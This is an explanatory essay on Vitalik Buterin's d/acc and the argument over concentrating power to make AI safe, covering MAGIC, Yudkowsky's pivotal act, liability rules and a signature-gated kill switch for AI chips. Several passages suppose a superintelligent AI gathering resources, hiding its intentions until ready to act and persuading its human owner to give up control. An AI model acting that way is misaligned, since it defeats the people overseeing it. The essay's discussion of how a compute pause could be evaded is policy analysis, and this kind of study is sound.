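# Vitalik Buterin's d/acc and the argument over concentrating power to make AI safe

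## What is d/acc, and which plans was Buterin arguing against?

d/acc is a programme for steering the development of technology. Vitalik Buterin set it out on 27 November 2023 in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly with no single operator in charge. The "acc" in the name stands for acceleration and the "d" for several things at once, chiefly defence and decentralization. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them from attackers, disease and hostile software, and to favour the kinds that work without a central authority. A second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), refines the idea. Writers often date it to 2024, but it appeared on 5 January 2025.

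Buterin agrees with people who fear that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost all mental work) could end humanity. But he disagrees with many of them about how to prevent this, because the solutions he kept hearing would put one well-guarded group in charge.

### The quarrels of autumn 2023

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) described markets and technology as a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. He urged people to push it along deliberately, and wrote that any deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder". Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers online at the same time. Its adherents hold that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible. Buterin's term, d/acc, changes one letter of e/acc.

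Fortune (2023) correctly presented Buterin's 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, but that description makes the two sound further apart than they are. Buterin accepts that delaying technology does enormous harm, and he sides with e/acc against slow approval of drugs and vaccines. He disagrees with Andreessen about the direction technology should take. He points out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to act in the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led to funding for research. In his view, new technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but only when people set out to make that happen, and the pursuit of profit alone will not lead them to the right technologies.

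He also treats AI as unlike any earlier technology. He grants that pessimists were wrong about the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, but he compares the rise of AI to humans overtaking monkeys, because AI is a new kind of mind that may become the dominant species on the planet. Some islands of civilization would survive a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic and could rebuild, whereas a superintelligent AI that turned on people might leave no survivors. He thinks this could happen through instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and protect itself. Humans hold resources it could use and are a threat to its safety. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. Those figures are guesses about something without precedent, and Buterin calls the hypothesis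 speculative. He takes it seriously because the arguments have survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, a non-profit board had authority over the business so that someone could stop it if the pursuit of profit became dangerous. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days. Buterin called the arrangement an "abject failure". By his account, five unaccountable people acted on secret information and gave no details of their reasoning until employees threatened to quit en masse, siding with their billionaire boss. The episode supports only part of his complaint, because a board that its own employees could defeat in under a week was hardly tyrannical. But it did show that a well-meant safety structure is worth little when nobody outside it can see or judge the reasons for its decisions. More generally,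 Buterin saw "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people extreme and opaque power and hope for the best.

### MAGIC

The near-term plan he names is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed the month before in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would face a global moratorium on training runs above a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse anything larger. Later they would track advanced chips and cut off exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

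Researchers inside the fence would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for versions they could prove safe. They would build more capable systems only after finding them. Work on narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before.

Buterin objects that a consortium which succeeded in building superintelligence would have "a natural path to becoming a de-facto minimal world government". Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose such a government, and they could fairly answer that he skips the stages in their plan, which starts with scientific tools and reaches general systems much later, if at all. Still, much in the plan supports his worry. The consortium would have a legal monopoly, its members would punish outsiders, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect its final systems to automate a large fraction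 of the work people now do. They promise open membership and a fair division of the benefits, but they give no voting rule and no way to remove the people in charge. They also set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible, and concede that centralizing safety research could slow it down.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, promises "democratic oversight" of MAGIC, but under this arrangement world leaders and AI experts, who are also a small group, would decide when further development is safe.

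### The pivotal act

The longer-term idea is the "pivotal act". As Buterin describes it, people build an AI that performs a single action, which rearranges the world so that humans stay in charge and defence becomes easier from then on. The term comes from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Their meaning is stricter than Buterin's in some respects and looser in others.

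In *Pivotal act*, a 2015 reference page on Arbital, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He calls the term "guarded", meaning that people will want to stretch it and must not. He compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace appears. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Changing the aces in the deck from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A gain of a single percentage point, from even odds to 51% red, would be well worth having, but Yudkowsky does not count it as pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because the dealing would continue as before.

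Yudkowsky explains why he thinks something so drastic is needed in *AGI Ruin*, an essay of June 2022. If the most careful laboratory builds an AI powerful enough to destroy the world and manages to make it safe, he expects five others to have the same capability within about two years, and one of them to be careless. He concludes that the careful laboratory must use its AI to stop the rest. His usual example is "burn all GPUs" (the chips that run AI), often retold as "melt all GPUs". He says outright that he does not advocate this, because the nanomachines would have to find chips all over the world, which would be needlessly hard to make safe. The example shows roughly how powerful an AI would need to be. He uses it to argue that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI weak enough to be harmless would be too weak to stop the next laboratory.

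Buterin's paraphrase resembles this definition but slants it. He correctly describes a single decisive step that changes the game, but the promise that defence becomes easier is in his own terms. The definition also does not require an AI, since a large enough improvement in human intelligence would qualify. He presents the pivotal act as part of a path towards "a minimal AI world government", whereas Arbital lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring as only a borderline case. His underlying worry still holds, because whoever could destroy every GPU on Earth would, at least for that moment, be stronger than everyone else combined, whatever they had promised to do next.

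Some people in the AI safety community dislike the concept for related reasons. The forum post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from one agent, because an institution's mere willingness to carry out such an act has harmful side effects. In the discussion under another post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, one commenter compares the problem to nuclear plant safety, which engineers achieve through many layers of protection, with little contribution from heroic rescues. The reply is that many plans sound helpful but never end the dangerous period, even when combined. Almost everything on Buterin's list is a layer of this sort, and no item on it would be pivotal by the card-deck standard. The argument over d/acc is largely about whether that standard is right.

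### Defence, decentralization, democracy, differential

Buterin gives the "d" four meanings, the first of which is defence. Some technologies make it easier to attack people, in the broad sense of acting against their interests, and others make it easier to protect them. The offence-defence balance describes how the two compare. "Differential", another of the four meanings, refers to choosing between technologies on that basis and advancing the protective ones ahead of the rest. Buterin acknowledges borrowing this idea from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers, many of whom worry about AI. Effective altruists call it differential technology development, and researchers at Oxford had set it out in 2022. He writes that an effective altruist can think of d/acc as a re-branding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

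Like Buterin, Hausenloy and colleagues invoke differential technological development, but they use it to justify a global monopoly. The principle covers which technologies to build first, but not who should control them. Buterin addresses control through d/acc's added emphasis on decentralization and democracy.

Buterin uses geography to connect the two halves. Switzerland gives its cantons a lot of power and settles major questions by referendum, and it could do this despite dangerous neighbours partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. In Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stateless peoples kept their independence in similar terrain. The Eurasian steppe, which horsemen could cross easily, produced the opposite kind of politics. He argues that people can live without a strong protector where defence is easy, but end up with one where it is hard. Three cases chosen to fit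 the argument are weak evidence for a general rule, and strong defences also protect petty despots. Buterin seems to have noticed the second problem, because he adds in the 2025 essay that he means defence as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism".

On a smaller scale, Buterin's experience advising Gitcoin supports the same conclusion. Gitcoin distributes money to public projects according to how many people contribute to each, and he once proposed letting contributors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Lots of people hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups are good at rewarding and bad at punishing, which is why even democratic organizations tend to leave punishment to a central board. Good defences reduce the need for punishment. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to read everyone's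 messages in search of hackers.

He divides defensive technology into four fields, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits:

- Physical defence covers weapons that shoot down missiles, but Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is the more underrated part. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war. Most deaths in a nuclear war, he expects, would come from broken supply chains.
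- Biological defence is largely about airborne disease. Balvi, a fund that grew out of an accidental cryptocurrency windfall, pays for air filtering among much else, on condition that the work is open source. In 2025 Buterin imagined a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because filters already clean most indoor air and 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket tester beeps. No government mandates anything. The story is an illustration and proves nothing about feasibility.
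- Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is. Here he favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. A person could show a website that they are a unique citizen of some country without disclosing which citizen, so the site can keep out spam without collecting identities.
- Information defence deals with falsehoods and scams, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Community Notes, on the social network Twitter (now X), attaches corrections written by users to posts. It displays the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, which are often different from the most popular ones.

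Buterin admits to some shoehorning in the last field, since tools that help a community find agreement are not really defending it from anybody.

### Taking the elements away one at a time

In the 2025 essay, Buterin offers a more useful test of what the definition excludes, removing one element at a time and asking what would go wrong.

Without its concern for defence, d/acc would be decentralized e/acc, in which everybody builds everything and no one is in charge. That may prevent a single human dictator from taking over. But where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. It also does nothing to stop AIs as a group from displacing humans.

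Defence without decentralization means safety by central control. The extreme version Buterin cites is a hypothetical world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" that uploads encrypted video and audio for machines to interpret. He objects that danger often comes from the centre, and his evidence is from Covid: governments funded research that may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and mandates produced a lasting backlash. The origin of the virus remains in dispute, and Buterin says only that the research "may" have started the pandemic. The WHO's slowness is the better example, because one body's mistake shaped precautions in many countries at once.

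A programme of decentralized defence without acceleration would try to slow technology or economic growth across the board. Buterin thinks this would forgo immense benefits and could not last, because without totalitarian enforcement, whoever cheats most cleverly gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but says it "cannot work forever". He asserts this without supporting it, and the claim is hard to reconcile with his praise for the Montreal Protocol, which Hausenloy and colleagues also cite as proof that countries can give up a dangerous technology together. However, industry could switch to a safer substitute under the protocol, and it is far from clear that superintelligence has one.

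Buterin wrote in 2023 that the four fields, which include air filters and cryptography, did not yet address "the big elephant in the room", superintelligence. He suggested building AI as a tool that extends human thinking, and eventually joining brains and machines so closely that the superintelligence would partly be us. By 2025 he conceded that this had felt disconnected from the rest of d/acc. He had also begun to consider what to do if there was no time for any of it, including a way to switch off most of the world's AI computing power for a year or two.

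## Why does Buterin distrust both a single guardian and a free-for-all?

Somebody would have to hold such a switch, and Buterin does not want any one government, company or international body to hold it. He has several reasons, and people who agree with one may not agree with the others.

### Rulers without limits

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin quotes the Chinese proverb "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". The ruler of a large empire could not watch everybody and had to work through local officials, who diluted his orders. This left room for local bullies, but it also limited how much harm a bad emperor could do. Modern transport made distance less of an obstacle, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI may remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he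 fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep tight control over a whole country.

Some of this has already begun. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Buterin described how the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, identify the participants by facial recognition, and knock on their doors days or months later. Soldiers are another check on rulers, because they can refuse orders. He credits humans in the chain of command with preventing nuclear wars and letting the Berlin Wall open. A dictator with an army of robots would not face that check, and could get drunk, read insults on Twitter and invade a neighbour the same evening.

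The Russian example shows that AI makes repression easier and less visible, but not that it makes a regime permanent, since Russia still has rivals and exiles beyond its borders. A tyranny would probably have to reach everywhere to last forever, so the argument is strongest against a world authority of the kind MAGIC might become. The argument doesn't support leaving AI alone either. Buterin said in the interview that carrying on as now and nationalizing AI could both end in totalitarianism.

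A guardian with good intentions could still cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Buterin pointed to the record of governments and the World Health Organization during Covid as evidence, and in *d/acc* he applies the lesson to AI. He thinks militaries are the most likely to build a disastrous superintelligence. They have shown in half a century of biological research that they will do frightening things and make mistakes, and a government that passes a safety rule will by default exempt its own armed forces and the companies close to them. An authority made up of governments could easily end up with the same exemptions.

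### What the polls measure

Buterin's other complaint is that people do not trust anybody with this much power. In November 2023 he asked on social media whether people would rather see AI monopolized by one group with a ten-year head start, or delayed by ten years for everyone. He ran nine polls, asking about three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them.

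Buterin admits that each of the nine polls was small, and relies on the uniformity of the results. That uniformity is weaker evidence of public opinion than it seems, because the people who answer his polls have mostly chosen to follow a man known for building systems without central authorities. The results suggest that this audience hardly cares who the monopolist is, so a better-designed consortium would not easily win them over.

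People can also distrust the option that is more likely to keep them alive. And a ten-year delay for everyone needs an enforcer who can impose it even on armies, which Buterin's question did not mention. An inspector with the power to close data centres is less dangerous than the sole owner of a superintelligence, but respondents who thought they were voting against concentrated power may still have voted for a lot of it.

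Although Buterin is an accelerationist, he wondered whether an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing a few developers, if the law also required permitted models to be open source.

Buterin made a better argument for taking distrust seriously in his interview with 80,000 Hours. Many people might accept their own government as ruler of the world, but far fewer would accept a major government chosen at random, which could be the American, Russian or Chinese one. Distrust of authority is therefore more than a libertarian quirk. Governments distrust one another too, which helps explain why many countries ban centralized American technology. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that he was relatively trusting of authority because he grew up in well-run Australia. Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia".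 Whoever is right about governments in general, other powers have a reason to race against a guardian they fear.

### Why one careless builder may be enough

The case for a single guardian is that if one misaligned superintelligence can kill everyone, protection has to reach every builder. Suppose ten independent developers each run a 5% risk of building such a system. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A lone guardian would have to run about eight times the risk of each developer to be as dangerous as all ten together. This calculation assumes that nobody could contain a failure, which believers in defence dispute, but it shows why many safety researchers are prepared to tolerate a monopoly they dislike.

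Buterin grants much of this. He writes in *My techno-optimism* that somebody will eventually create a superintelligent AI unless a world government can detect and stop every small group working with laptops and individual GPUs. In the interview, he also acknowledged that a central authority could press a kill switch and that rivals would have less reason to cut corners. He said an AI that performs one pivotal act and then disappears might be easier to build and agree on than an AI that governs. His example was an AI told to complete the entire d/acc programme and burn every chip farm, to give humanity a couple more decades.

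This would deliver nearly everything on his own list, but nobody outside the project could be sure its owners would let the AI stop. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares such hopes to bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes, and doubts that people can reach a decentralized future by centralized means. It also notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists for the US National Security Agency to pursue, but argues that the loss of freedom was not worth it. These precedents are weaker than they look, because Americans survived to make that judgment in hindsight, and nobody could do so if a superintelligence killed everyone.

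The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely disaster is. In 2024 Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9%, down from 10% the year before. If the risk is 8 or 9%, a guardian that removed all of it but brought a 10% chance of permanent tyranny would be a bad choice for anyone who thinks tyranny is about as bad as extinction. Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky does, would accept a guardian with a much higher risk of tyranny.

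### What happens to a laboratory that plans a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) accepts that artificial general intelligence could cause human extinction, and that if other projects continue after the first safe one, one of them probably will cause it. But he disagrees that the first laboratory should therefore use its AI to shut down the others by force. He asks how such a plan would affect people long before anyone carried it out.

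A laboratory with that intention would need staff who accepted its hostility towards the rest of the world. Critch predicts that they would struggle to cooperate with other institutions and, as the team grew, would start to distrust one another. People who left would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take greater risks to get ahead. If the laboratory obtained a powerful enough AI, it would be under pressure to act rashly before anyone could stop it. These predictions are plausible, but Critch had no case to test them on, since by his own account the successful laboratories did not have such plans.

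He proposes that a laboratory instead show its surprising new capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He even wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, but he insists that AI laboratories should not be the ones planning to build such tools.

One commenter replied that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, because telling people that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to care. Yudkowsky made the point more sharply in a comment on Critch's follow-up, *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which imagined a worldwide network of pulse emitters acting as an "immune system" against rogue AI. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face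 if they refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about such things being scary, because vague plans only sound gentler.

Yudkowsky is right that sharing the work among institutions still involves force. But much of the harm Critch predicts comes from a private competitor that intends to attack its rivals. A public body that announced its powers in advance and answered to several governments would give those rivals less reason to panic, though it would still worry Buterin.

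Another defender of pivotal acts in the same discussion thought there would be no time for persuasion. He expected an AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first general AI. He also expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so any unnecessary hurdle for the careful projects could be fatal. He compared such hurdles to the US Food and Drug Administration's blocking of Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but caused much more by leaving people untested. As a gentler alternative to destroying chips, he suggested using AI to create fast-running simulations of human brains, then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers to watch AI projects and intervene where necessary. This would destroy less property, but whoever ran those copies might be even more powerful than whoever destroyed the chips.

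### Regulating AI while fearing governments

Buterin still needs some way to restrain AI. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that regulators should explicitly exempt anything that runs on realistic consumer hardware. The main benefits of open models are that users keep their data private, can adapt the model and know nobody will withdraw it. Governments could regulate the largest systems without destroying these benefits, which apply mostly to models small enough to run at home.

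He also wanted to keep the scope of AI safety narrow. The United Nations won wide membership partly because it was weak and did not try to settle every question of human rights at once. Nuclear weapons inspectors have intrusive powers, but only over nuclear weapons. AI has no equally clear boundary. Buterin fears that people would fight for control of any body strong enough to enforce a pause, then turn it against other technologies, such as the genetic enhancement of human intelligence.

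For the time being, Buterin liked the British government's approach in 2024, which was to regulate little but learn to evaluate models so that it could act competently at a critical moment. Governments that act too early, he said, cry wolf and make enemies. He conceded that nobody knows whether there will be a clear alarm before it is too late. The exemption for home computers has a similar weakness, because he expects that even a laptop will eventually be able to run a superintelligence. He presents all of this as buying time. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, May 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", a term for systems that give people safety and coordination without taking away their freedom, which describes his goal for regulation more clearly than the means of reaching it.

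### Why many AIs may not stay many

People who oppose a global monopoly often prefer polytheistic AI, a world in which many countries, companies and individuals have AIs and none is much stronger than the rest. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that any political theory from before superintelligence would favour such a world. He doubts it would last, partly because of what he has seen at Ethereum.

Thousands of computers run the Ethereum network, and their operators can choose between several programs that do the same job. If most of them used one program, a single bug could disrupt the whole network. The share of Prysm, the most popular program, fell from above 70% to below 45% by November 2023. Buterin stresses in *My techno-optimism* that this happened because people in the community saw the danger and pressed operators to switch, not because the market did it automatically.

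The example is encouraging as well as worrying, since the pressure worked. But Ethereum's operators shared an interest in keeping the network healthy, and Prysm was software with no plans of its own. A leading AI company would resist losing its share, and a leading AI might too. *reply to vitalik on d acc* also questions whether social pressure can last, since followers would have to keep passing the culture on long after everyone who now believes in d/acc is dead. Religions, markets and democracy have managed something similar, but incentives tend to reshape a culture over time.

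Growth could also upset the balance. If all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between any two AIs' capabilities stays the same. If they improve faster than exponentially, because a more capable AI is also better at improving itself, small leads widen. As a purely hypothetical example, if an AI's speed of improvement were proportional to the square of its capability, an AI that started 10% ahead of another would be 11 times as capable by the time the weaker one had grown tenfold. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap by one developer, such as a discovery that multiplies its computing power by 100. That developer would use the discovery at once and find all the other improvements before anyone else could. Buterin does not know whether AI will develop like this, but in such unfamiliar conditions he would not count on competing AIs staying close in capability.

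In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019), who writes about AI risk, gives a reason to expect concentration even without a sudden leap. Large companies have many advantages over small ones, but they do not grow forever because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than their number. Employees have their own aims, hide information and need supervision. A company whose workers were all copies of one AI, loyal to the chief executive, would avoid almost all of those costs. Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not run an entire economy. Some countries might realize this too, nationalize everything under a single AI and outcompete those that refused. A reader linked to Dai's argument beneath Buterin's essay the day after the essay appeared. The argument is a serious problem for d/acc, which depends on small groups being able to compete with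 larger ones.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the reasoning compelling for AIs that share one person's aims, but questioned whether it extends to whole economies. He argued that laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful, and that a less efficient country does not vanish. Dai answered that rivalry for wealth, prestige and military power would push countries to centralize, and that those which held out would lose influence over the future. He also recalled that many Western intellectuals once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, as he was doing. He does not mention that an economy run by copies of one AI would share all of that AI's flaws, much as a network run entirely on Prysm would share its bugs.

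### Merging with the machines

Even a stable balance between superintelligences would not satisfy Buterin, because he thinks humans would become pets. When he asked people which fictional future with superintelligent AI they would like to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which AIs called Minds look after comfortable humans. Buterin observes that the Minds are in charge and the humans mostly run errands for them. He thinks the obedient computers of *Star Trek* would be a passing stage, since societies that let machines decide would outcompete those that did not. A human master of a superintelligence would be like an eight-year-old who legally owned an adult, and the adult could probably persuade the child to give up ownership.

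To avoid both a single guardian and a free-for-all, Buterin proposes making humans part of the superintelligence. The first steps are ordinary tools, such as drawing software in which an artist and an AI correct each other's work. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, shortening the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later stages might include biological enhancement and uploading minds to computers. Buterin argues that human feedback at every step would leave less high-level planning to the AI and so make it less likely to act against human values. The programme would also give engineers something to build, whereas the safety movement mostly tells them to stop. He wants open-source developers to lead it because few people would want Microsoft or Huawei to have access to their thoughts.

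Critics of the essay objected that this gets the order wrong. They argued that a device that writes to the brain can change what its user values, so preserving human values should begin with people as they are now and first do no harm. Buterin acknowledges that the change is irreversible and may favour the powerful, but says independent superintelligent AIs would make every such problem worse. That may be true, but it does not explain how anyone could tell whether human values had survived the merger.

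In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin also objected that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before the interfaces were ready. He added that a human inside a superintelligence might be useless, like a bird inside an aeroplane built to fly quickly from New York to London. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas intelligence is largely about dealing with other minds in complicated social situations, for which evolution has prepared humans well. He added that engineers already build AI around humans, in the sense that they train it on terabytes of text and video that humans made.

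This explains why human culture is useful for making an AI, but not why the finished AI would need a living person. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually favour minds without a human part, or even without consciousness. Wiblin said somebody would have to ban AI that runs without humans to prevent that. The ban would have to apply to every AI developer in the world, and Buterin has not said who could enforce it without becoming the guardian he fears.

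## If superintelligence is only years away, is building defences enough?

Of the replies to his first essay, Buterin found the one from people who work on AI safety most compelling. As he restates their argument in *d/acc*, his programme would make sense if strong AI were fifty years away, but artificial general intelligence looks likely in three years and superintelligence three years after that, which is too soon to finish everything on his list. He wrote this in January 2025, so superintelligence would arrive around the start of 2031. On this argument, people would have to slow the dangerous work as well as speed up the protective work, and that would take regulation strong enough to upset powerful people.

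A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI risk write, raised a related objection to Buterin's argument that version N+1 of a civilization's technology fixes the problem caused by version N. The reader pointed out that smog, acid rain and the ozone hole had existed for years before anyone dealt with them, whereas if version N kills everybody, nobody will be around to build version N+1. The objection is stronger against Buterin's historical examples than against d/acc itself, because an air filter fitted before a pandemic protects people from a virus nobody has identified yet. But someone has to fit the filter in time, so the strength of the objection still depends on how many years are left.

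Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered no specific way to slow AI development, beyond "vague appeals" not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. He then asked what regulation he would support if the risk is high and there may be only five years left. He proposed liability first and, in case that was too weak, an emergency switch for AI hardware.

### Making somebody pay

Buterin wanted to avoid a fault he saw in SB-1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. Many critics called the bill a threat to open source, but he disagreed because so few models were that expensive. He thought the larger problem was that the threshold suited only the AI of that moment. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained an excellent model for $6 million, and developers were starting to use more of their computing power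 for running models than for training them.

Liability does not depend on such details, because anyone who causes damage can be sued for it however the AI works. Buterin considers four groups who might have to pay:

- Users decide what an AI is for. If they had to pay for the damage, they would prefer AIs that respond closely to their wishes over AIs that act independently. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, but Buterin answers that the average customer has enough to lose to demand safe products from developers.
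- Deployers are the companies that offer a model as a service, and they could take more care over what they offer. Nobody fills this role when people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, though Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.
- Developers could make a model safer before releasing it. Buterin suggests a kind of tax on control. People could release things they do not control, but if they kept control they would have to use some of it, say 20%, for public purposes.
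- Owners of equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, would pay for having left it insecure. Buterin considers this idea under-explored and very much in the spirit of d/acc, because it would push people everywhere to protect their computers and biology laboratories.

Liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and if everyone dies, nobody can sue. Making equipment owners liable partly avoids this problem because they would improve their security before a disaster, but only if they knew of a precaution that would work against a very capable AI.

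These rules would also do little about militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of disaster. He admits that liability does not deal with such "above-the-law" actors. A court can bankrupt a software company, but it will struggle to examine its own country's secret weapons programme and has no power over another country's.

### A switch for industrial AI chips

If he were convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability, Buterin would choose a soft pause. Governments would prepare in advance to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. One way to prepare is to register AI hardware and verify its location. He also sketches a more advanced system:

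1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in all new industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Every week, three major international bodies each issue a digital signature, a code that only its owner can produce but anyone can check. At least one of the three has no military ties.
3. The trusted chip lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three signatures.
4. The same signatures work on every device. Nobody can authorize one data centre without authorizing all the others.

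Buterin intends the last step to prevent exemptions for armies. A law closing data centres can exempt the defence ministry, whereas these signatures would work for everyone or for no one. The chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, so that the three bodies could not issue them in secret. Developers would hardly notice the system until an emergency. Buterin also thinks people would resist extending it to home computers because going online every week would be a nuisance.

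If the world had a million chips' worth of computing power, a 90% cut would leave 100,000 running and a 99% cut would leave 10,000. Without the signatures, every device that needs them stops, so they cannot be used to cut computing power to a chosen level. The size of the cut depends on how much of the world's hardware has a trusted chip. The 10,000 to 100,000 chips' worth still running would be consumer hardware, older equipment and anything else without one.

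Getting to that point could take years. If total computing power doubled annually and all new hardware had the trusted chip from today, hardware without it would fall to 10% of the total after about three years and four months, and to 1% after six years and eight months. Superintelligence would already exist by then on the timeline Buterin was responding to. Faster growth or refitting old machines would shorten the wait.

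Other ways of checking a pause are not ready either. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, says that today a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better verification would let data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a treaty less costly and so, in his view, more likely.

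### Who controls the switch?

Buterin's scheme would create a new central power, though a narrower one than the monopoly proposed for MAGIC. The three bodies could not use their signatures to build a superintelligence or to favour an ally. But because all three must sign, any one of them could stop most of the world's AI, or threaten to do so unless it got its way on an unrelated issue. A shutdown might also happen by accident. If each body had a 2% chance per year of failing to sign because of a political quarrel or a stolen key, the chance that at least one failed in a given year would be about 6%.

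All three bodies would also have to agree to end a pause. Buterin wants it to last one or two years, but nothing in his outline prevents a single body from prolonging it. Requiring only two of the three signatures would solve this, but then starting a pause in an emergency would take two refusals instead of one. Buterin had told 80,000 Hours that people would fight for control of any organization strong enough to enforce a pause, and he does not explain why they would not fight over these three.

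Somebody must also recognize when to use the switch. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it, from "risk evaluation", the ability to judge how dangerous that development is. Buterin's scheme provides the first, but for the second he relies on warning signs, such as an AI close to superintelligence starting to do things that risk catastrophe. But a sufficiently capable AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act. Buterin hopes that cutting the AI's computing power could decide a fast battle between it and humanity, but hardware that had just received its signatures could keep running for up to a week.

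Hidden chips would matter more during a pause than before it. If the world had a million chips and a government hid 10,000 of them, it would have 1% of the world's computing power. If a pause then left everyone else with 10,000 chips in total, its share would rise to half. Buterin proposes random inspections, but a country able to make its own chips could leave out the trusted component, and its army would have the strongest reason to do so.

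Better algorithms would also weaken the pause. Buterin argues that limits on hardware should survive changes in technology because the quality of AI depends heavily on computing power, but his DeepSeek example shows that developers can sometimes achieve much more with much less of it. He also estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. If the supercomputer is 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, that requires a tenfold improvement every year from hardware and software together. If software alone improved at that rate, it would cancel out a 90% cut in computing power after one year and a 99% cut after two. Progress would probably be slower, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but the figures suggest that the scheme could delay AI by about one or two years at most. The switch would also stop helping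 once laptops were powerful enough, because it deliberately exempts them. Buterin calls both the switch and liability temporary stopgaps.

People who want superintelligence have the opposite worry, that a pause might last too long. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on the momentum of investment, and that a pause would probably bring an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress. Even an unused pause switch might frighten investors if they thought it could cost them two years of income. Many supporters of a pause would be happy with that result.

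### Should one country get ahead first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, would also limit hardware, but only after the United States had won the AI race. As Buterin describes the plan, the United States should gain a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to sign an agreement limiting how much AI it may run. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization. He would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate.

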